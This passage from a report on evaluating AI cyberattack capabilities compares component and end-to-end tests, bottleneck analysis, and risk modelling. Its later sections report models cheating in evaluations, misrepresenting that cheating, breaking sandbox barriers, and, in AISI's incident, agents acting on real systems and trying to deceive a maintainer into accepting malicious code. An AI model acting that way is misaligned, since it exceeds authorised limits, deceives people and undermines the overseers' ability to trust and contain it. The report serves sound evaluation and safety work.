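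Attackers who can supply every other step of an attack can often manage the remaining one too, in which case the model saves them time but doesn't make a new attack possible. The time saved can still be enormous, as it was for XBOW. So this argument for counting success against one component is strong if the component used to take experts months to defeat, and weak if it takes them an afternoon. It also depends on who can use the model. A developer can keep some skilled attackers out by checking the identity of its most capable users, but nobody can do that for a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

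Supporters of a component rule can also point out that many real targets lack full defences. An exploit that fails against a patched browser with its sandbox on may work against an old one, and an unmonitored network will not stop an attacker whose activity is easy to detect. Reports of real attacks in autumn 2026 give some evidence on this point.

### What attackers exploited in autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software in which an AI model plans an attack, runs ordinary security tools and decides what to do next. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), developers built these programs for authorised security testing. The best known, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October. Many attackers ran the programs on cheap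 models that anyone can download, or on commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers.

The weaknesses the NCSC found were familiar. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) lists passwords left in published code, factory-set passwords, missing login checks and badly configured services. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers access they could use later. The NCSC thought good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

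The US experience was similar. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin of 1 December, reports many incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA says the software let attackers work faster, attack more organisations and try more ways into each, but did not change their techniques or the flaws they targeted.

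These reports confirm that many organisations, including important ones, lack defences that a hardened test network would have. They give much weaker support for counting the component tests that developers publish most often, because the attackers did not need a browser exploit or a zero-day to use a password left in public. The tests closest to these attacks are probably those on small, weakly defended networks, such as AISI's The Last Ones, and a rule that counted only hardened networks would have ignored them.

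The evidence also has gaps. Neither agency gave a number of attacks, so outsiders can't tell how large the rise was. The NCSC described the activity as noisy and easy to detect, so its sample probably contains too many clumsy attacks. An intruder who quietly used a zero-day would be less likely to appear in it. The autumn attacks don't refute the NCSC's older forecast for the period to 2027, which expected the most important development to come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development, the skills that ExploitBench and similar tests measure. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that three weeks before the NCSC's November warning, officials had said that software makers were finding far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The officials' statement and the November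 warning can both be true if attackers were still doing well enough with old weaknesses.

Scores against hardened targets matter most to well-defended organisations and to anyone who depends on them. A bank that has fixed weaknesses such as factory-set passwords and unpatched software has little to fear from a program that mostly looks for them. A model that can break into a hardened network is a new danger to that bank, whereas a company with an exposed password was already at risk from a much weaker model.

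After AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC warned against reading them as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. But the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that do not meet the government's recommended standards. It expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks, but detection helps only those who respond in time. The price of computing would not protect these companies, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168, and Goemans and colleagues assume that even a non-technical beginner can spend up to $1,000 on an attack.

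### The case for counting only complete attacks

A component test can raise a false alarm because a layer of defense it leaves out might have stopped the attack. At the water utility, defenders quickly isolated the three workstations that CISA's red team had reached by phishing. If a model had written the phishing emails and an evaluator had scored only whether they worked, the model would have passed three times. An end-to-end test would have counted the first attack as a failure.

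This is the best reason to prefer end-to-end tests, but cyber ranges also leave out layers, and few include people who respond. Anyone who applies the argument consistently will count only attacks on defended live networks, and no published test shows Astra succeeding at one. A developer that strictly followed such a rule would not have strengthened its safeguards in 2026. Attackers can also choose their victims, so one who fails at the water utility can move on to the other organisation in CISA's exercise, where nobody acted effectively on the alerts.

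Critics of component tests also say that the tests saturate quickly. Saturation matters less for a threshold than for a ranking, because the developer only needs to know whether the model is above the threshold, and a perfect score shows that it is. If the threshold is in the wrong place, the remedy is to move it. End-to-end tests don't necessarily last longer either, since models completed Zero Energy the first time AISI used it.

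The last objection is that a component rule could restrict useful models too soon. Security staff need many of the same skills as attackers, because the surest way to show that a flaw is serious is to exploit it. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in November that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month, with AI speeding up the work. If a component rule had placed Astra's limits on earlier, weaker models, it might have slowed some of that work, and it would not have affected attackers who use downloadable models.

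Programmes for trusted users, such as OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, reduce this problem. They probably work better for large security companies than for the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software, who may not have the time or credentials to apply. Restrictions on the leading models can also give defenders time to patch, by delaying wide access to those models' skills for several months. KBY Technologies reports an AISI estimate that downloadable models are four to six months behind the best ones, and says the NCSC expects them to reach comparable cyber ability during 2027. Whether the delay justifies the restrictions depends largely on whether they also slow down the people doing the patching.

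### How bad is each mistake?

Suppose a developer assesses 20 models, four of which could carry out a seriously harmful attack. All four pass a component test, but so do eight of the 16 harmless models, so the component rule raises eight false alarms. Only two of the dangerous models pass an end-to-end test, and none of the harmless ones do, so the end-to-end rule raises no false alarms but misses two dangerous models. In this example, the component rule is better if missing one dangerous model is more than four times as bad as restricting a harmless one.

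Real developers can't count the misses, because they don't know for certain which models are dangerous, and they can check the false alarms only by running better tests. So two people can accept every published test result and still support different rules because they disagree about the harm.

The ratio also changes with how the developer releases the model. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the company can tighten its safeguards when new evidence arrives, though some harm may already have happened, but it can't undo the release of a model that anyone can download. A developer could reasonably decide that the same component score is high enough to rule out publishing a model's weights but too low to rule out offering the model to paying customers under supervision.

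False alarms also do less harm if the response is mild. Many customers would object if the developer responded to a success against one component by blocking all help with exploits, but few would object to closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. Much of the case against counting components depends on the assumption that a single result must trigger every restriction.

### Counting a component that removes a bottleneck

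A middle position is to count success against one component if it removes a *bottleneck* from a real attack, meaning a step that takes so much time, money or skill that it stops many attackers. Writing a browser exploit would usually count, but producing an input that only crashes a program usually wouldn't. OpenAI uses the same idea in its High level, which covers models that remove the bottlenecks to scaling up attacks.

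In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a method for finding bottlenecks. They started with more than 12,000 recorded cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks. Many of the requests were mundane, such as help with a script or a more persuasive email. The records therefore show more about what attackers wanted than about what worked.

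From these cases and other records of real incidents, the researchers chose seven common patterns of attack: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, zero-day attacks, and two ways of abusing flawed websites. To find the expensive phases, ten of Google's security experts estimated the days of work and direct expenses that each phase would require if 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach, were repeated without AI. The researchers called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

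| Phase of the attack | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malware or exploit | 9 | 35.9% |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Carrying out the final objective | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploiting the flaw | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | 8.3% |
| Controlling the compromised machines remotely | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installing software that keeps access | 2 | 3.2% |

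An evaluator can use these shares to weight the components differently. A model that did all the preparation for free would cut the cost of an average attack by about 36%, while one that did all the installation for free would cut it by about 3%, however well it scored on an installation test.

Finally, the researchers matched 50 unpublished challenges to the bottlenecks. The challenges, from Pattern Labs (now Irregular), covered finding and exploiting flaws, avoiding detection, and attacking simulated networks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a long-outdated Google model, solved 11. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model would mainly help attackers work faster and attack more targets, without giving them important new abilities. The NCSC and CISA described the attacks of autumn 2026 in much the same way.

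Bottlenecks can also change quickly. In the old Gemini results, the model succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and in about 6% of attempts at exploiting vulnerabilities. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's small tasks about avoiding detection and 100% on those about finding and exploiting flaws. The challenges differ, so the numbers are only loosely comparable, but the order has reversed. An evaluator who still used the 2025 list of bottlenecks would give a lot of weight to exploit development, which the best models now do easily, and might give too little to avoiding detection, which they still often fail to do.

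Another weakness of the method is its low 10% threshold for bottlenecks. With seven phases, the average share is about 14%, so a phase that costs less than average can still be a bottleneck. The table lists 34 bottlenecks for 13 attacks, an average of between two and three each. A rule that counted success at any bottleneck would therefore not be much stricter than one that counted success against any component.

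The estimates also assume an attacker with the skills of a typical security expert at Google, valued at $500,000 a year. Writing an exploit is expensive for that expert, but an amateur couldn't do it on any budget he could afford, and he couldn't do several of the other steps either. The evaluator therefore has to say which attacker faces the bottleneck, because an exploit may be the only step a spy agency is missing, while a beginner who has it still can't complete the attack.

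The study's 13 attacks were selected for their large actual or potential impact, so they also provide little evidence about the steps at which defenders usually stop intruders. A step that takes an attacker little effort but triggers an alarm every time may protect a company better than one that takes more effort, and only a test with an active defender would show this.

The step that AI made easier in the attacks of autumn 2026 was probably searching thousands of systems for the few with an exposed password. Many attackers had found that too tedious to be worth the effort. No single search needs much skill, so a test of the hardest task a model can complete would miss the change. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how long a model takes and how well it can repeat a task against many targets, as well as its success rate. Under the bottleneck rule, a model with modest scores could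 count as dangerous because it is inexpensive to run and can repeat the search many times.

### Turning scores into estimates of harm

Some researchers want to replace these judgements with estimates of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) criticises developers' frameworks for setting thresholds on what a model can do but not on the harm that results. A developer that doesn't estimate the harm can't say how much its safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

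In a simple model from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the expected harm from one type of attack is the number of attacks times the chance that each succeeds times the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it.

Suppose attackers launch 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI triples either the number of attacks or the success rate (to 6%) alone, the harm rises to $60 million. A capability test is designed to detect the higher success rate, but the additional attacks do as much harm. If AI triples both, the harm rises by $160 million to $180 million, and that increase is twice the sum of the two separate increases.

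The most detailed public attempt comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack. They calculated the number of attacks from the number of attackers and how often each one tries, and broke each attack into steps with their own chances of success. They first estimated the harm without AI, then asked how each number would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses flaws that earned bug bounties.

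Nine security experts made these estimates for one kind of attack, discussed their disagreements and then revised their answers. For the other kinds, the researchers had language models stand in for experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The researchers then drew many random combinations from the estimates by computer to get a range of possible harm for each kind of attack. The AI of 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine kinds of attack. No single factor explained most of the increase, which came from more attackers, more attempts, more successes or more damage, depending on the attack.

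This approach lets an evaluator give partial credit for success against one component. A high exploit score might raise the chance of success at one step and leave the others unchanged, and the evaluator could then calculate the effect on the whole attack. But the most important estimate, how a benchmark score translates into success in a real attack, still comes from expert opinion. People who disagree about whether a component result shows danger will disagree about that estimate for the same reasons. The experts' estimates also varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so they were least certain about the most capable models.

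Cybench is now saturated, so GPT-6 Astra and a much weaker model would get the same estimate unless another benchmark separated them. The language models that stood in for experts also gave lower estimates of total risk than the humans did, especially for harder tasks, so a developer that relied on the models' estimates might set its threshold too high.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. A year earlier, Goemans and colleagues had gone further and expressed their threshold in words, because they thought a number would suggest a precision that nobody had. Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers help experts find exactly where they disagree. That is a good reason to build models that produce them, but not to let one decide how a developer treats its AI. For now, a developer could use such a model to see which assumptions change the answer.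 If an estimate doubles when the experts' view of one step changes slightly, that step is a good candidate to test next.

Records of real attacks could replace some of the guesses. If the NCSC and CISA published monthly counts of AI-assisted incidents, along with the share that succeeded and the weaknesses involved, modellers could check whether the growth since September came from more attempts or from better ones.

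## Can tests on full stacks be run reliably and safely?

An estimate of harm can be no more reliable than the test scores it uses. Tests on whole networks can go wrong in more ways than component tests because they involve more machines and software, and the model works for longer with more freedom. These errors can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

| Source of error | Example | Usual effect on the score |
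|---|---|---|
| Unintended shortcut | The router fault in Zero Energy | Too high |
| Cheating | The model looks up the solution or attacks the system that runs the test | Too high, if nobody notices |
| Budget too small | The run ends while the model is still making progress | Too low |
| Weak supporting software | The model lacks a tool it needs or loses track of a long plan | Too low |
| Broken task | A wrong setting makes the objective unreachable | Too low, and the model may cheat more |
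| Defences unlike those in production | Credential Guard switched off, or no careless employees | Either |

Running a test many times reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't remove an error that affects every run. The router fault gave the models on Zero Energy the same shortcut each time, and nobody could have found it from the success rate alone, so somebody has to look at what the models did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that tests of AI agents depend on many pieces of software, any of which may have bugs, and that a pass rate shows whether a model succeeded but not how.

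Weak supporting software can also hold a model back in every run. Testers can check for this by giving the model a second set of tools, as Lee and Brumley did with GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench.

### Cheating

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that models had tried to cheat in all of AISI's cyber evaluations. AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks the task's rules or goes outside its scope, and the model takes it to reach the goal in a way the testers did not intend. Without being prompted to, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target (including the one they were running on) and probed the testing software for the answer.

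The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks the developer's training methods matter more.

AISI got these figures by having another AI model read the record of each run and mark any cheating. To estimate how many cases this monitor missed, AISI tested it on cases that people had already found. That test can't cover kinds of cheating that people also overlook, so the true rates may be higher, and AISI treats its figures as minimums.

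Asking the model about what it did is not a reliable alternative. When AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often presented it as allowed. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

These figures count attempts. AISI also reviews the records by hand, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. The review takes time and can't always make a test's results reliable. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Checking is harder on a large range, where a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens.

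Evaluators must also decide how to score runs in which they catch a model cheating. Suppose that in 100 runs, a model succeeds honestly in 30, succeeds by cheating in 10 and fails in 60. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as success, 30% if it counts as failure and 33% if evaluators drop the 10 runs with cheating. None of these is clearly right, because the model might have succeeded honestly in some of those 10 runs if it had kept trying.

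A model that breaks into the testing system has shown real hacking skill, and a real attacker would not be bound by the test's rules. Evaluators should therefore leave such a run out of the score for the intended task but report it as evidence of what the model can do.

### Budgets

A model that runs out of its token budget gets the same score as one that lacks the skill. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, warned that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. A few months later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect by raising the budget step by step and recording how the results changed.

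On AISI's single cyber tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. The latest models improved further with more than 100 million. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million.

A low token limit can cut off long attacks while still allowing a full attempt at shorter tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. A model needs roughly thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work.

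AISI summarises results on its single tasks as a *time horizon*, which here means the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes with 80% success. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The higher limit also made progress look faster, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. The trend among models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper.

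Extra tokens don't help on every test. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. So a small budget distorts cyber tests more than most others.

Evaluators can check whether a failure reflects a model's ability by raising the token budget until the score stops improving. AISI is trying to determine how large that budget must be. But tests also become too easy sooner when the budget is large. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without a token limit, success rates on AISI's single tasks would be too high for reliable estimates of time horizons. A low limit can keep an old test useful for ranking models, but it is a poor basis for a capability threshold because attackers can use more tokens.

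### What a dozen runs can establish

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, but that doesn't prove it would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 73.5% would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so 73.5% is the lower end of the usual "exact" 95% confidence interval. The table gives this interval for several of AISI's results, assuming the runs were independent.

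| Model and range | Successful runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Mythos Preview (first version), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview (newer version), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, The Last Ones | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |

The two versions of Mythos Preview may be equally good. If they were, a gap at least as wide as three successes against six would appear in about 37% of such comparisons. The last row covers runs with the full budget of 100 million tokens. AISI gave Opus 4.5 only five of these runs, and all five failed. Its true success rate is probably much lower than 52%, since even the stronger Opus 4.6 completed only half the steps on average, but five failures are too few to show that on their own.

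More runs would narrow these intervals at a modest price. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 72 times out of 72, the interval would start at 95%, and the runs would cost about $12,000 at the median price. Evaluators can also save money with optstop, a free tool from AISI that keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise.

But 72 runs on one network would be weak evidence about other networks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that testers can make statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, but it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. Suppose a model always succeeds on half of all company networks and never on the other half. Twelve runs on one network would produce either 12 successes or none, and either result would be misleading about companies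 in general.

As evidence about companies in general, the Zero Energy result is one success on one network, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 2.5–100%. Even that interval is valid only if the network was chosen at random from those that companies use, but AISI designed it. One run on each of 12 different networks would be much more informative than 12 runs on the same one.

### Five months to build

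Extra networks take a long time to build, however. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and both Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them. According to Constantin, AISI ran its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in a few days, between 10 and 13 November.

Models also keep improving while the builders work. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that the time horizon on its single cyber tasks, meaning the length of task a model can complete, doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, it slightly more than doubles in five months. The trend was 60% steeper with the larger budget, and at that rate it would more than triple. A range just beyond the best models when work starts could therefore be within their reach when it opens.

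A range remains useful after the best model has solved it. GPT-5.6 Sol still fails Zero Energy, and AISI expects to test models from other developers. AISI could also use the range to find out when a model that anyone can download gains the same ability. It can make the range harder without building a new one, by repairing the router, restoring the missing Windows protections and adding defenders.

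Testing on real products avoids much of the work of building targets, because manufacturers supply the products and keep improving them. Irregular uses such products in FrontierCyber, and GPT-6 Astra left more than 60% of the challenges unsolved. But as in a live organisation, the targets change when manufacturers fix flaws. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping the old version, though it will no longer represent the current product.

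### When models under test reached real systems

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems and found that AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

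In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

The agents did not break out of their test environment. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the objective seem impossible to reach within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

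The incident was a problem for the measurements as well as for security. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left. The runs were therefore not independent, so a confidence interval that assumes independence would be too narrow.

Two other incidents were already public. In July, OpenAI said that its models had caused the break-in at Hugging Face during a run of ExploitGym. Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that the test environment was supposed to be isolated. The other incident involved Anthropic and Irregular. In all of these cases, CyberScoop notes, the agents were trying to solve the challenge they had been given.

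OpenAI paused some training, strengthened the isolation and network controls around training, and monitored it more closely. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Capability tests usually run without such safeguards, so they need other protection.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that three changes allowed AISI to resume most of its testing by 1 October. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Monitoring tracks each run in real time and can block an action that goes too far. AISI also now designs its tests assuming that a capable model may exceed its instructions. It is adding checks that models can solve each task by the intended route, which should make scores more reliable and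 models less likely to cheat.

The second change deals with a delay that had let the agents continue for days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* quotes Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, warning that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough".

### Why realism makes containment harder

Many features that make a test realistic also give the model more opportunity to do harm outside the test. Real attackers download tools, so a realistic test needs internet access or a good substitute. They deceive employees, so the test needs people to deceive. They work for days, so testers must monitor the model for days. They also use models without safeguards when they can get them. Removing any of these features makes the test safer but less like a real attack. Zero Energy, for example, had no internet access.

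Evaluators can safely recover some of the realism. They could put copies of the tools that attackers commonly download on a server inside the range, and use AI models to play the employees. They can't make a test on a live organisation safe in the same way, because the test targets the people and systems it puts at risk.

Containment also becomes less reliable as models get better at hacking. Software such as virtual machines and network filters isolates a test range, and GPT-6 Astra broke through 10 of the 22 barriers of this general kind in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench. Even a model that stays inside may learn a lot about its surroundings. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite measures meant to prevent this. Identifying its tester might change how a model behaves.

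Evaluators can't count on the model to behave well, either. Astra never attacked the surrounding systems in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident. But four weeks after OpenAI published that result, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in AISI's own simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks target software that other people rely on. The two tests involved different situations, so both results can be right. A model's restraint in one test is a poor reason to weaken the barriers in another.

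### How component tests compare

Component tests avoid many of these difficulties. Most need only one or a few machines, so evaluators can run many copies at once and start each from the same state. At the per-token cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, a task limited to 2.5 million tokens would cost at most about $6. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks also covers hundreds of different flaws, so one unusual target has less effect on its average.

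Component tests are also easier to contain, because a model that has the source code and the necessary tools can usually work offline. But the Hugging Face incident began in a component test, so evaluators can't assume that a test is safe because its target is small.

The main weakness of component tests is that a model may remember an answer from its training data instead of working it out, a problem called *contamination*. OpenAI collected newer V8 flaws for this reason, but descriptions of those flaws will probably be in the training data of later models, and someone will then have to collect new ones.

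A model is less likely to succeed from memory on a private range with no planted route, because there is no published solution to remember, although the range's software may contain well-known flaws. The range loses some of that protection if its designers release it so that others can check the results, as the Fudan University researchers did with AgentCyberRange.
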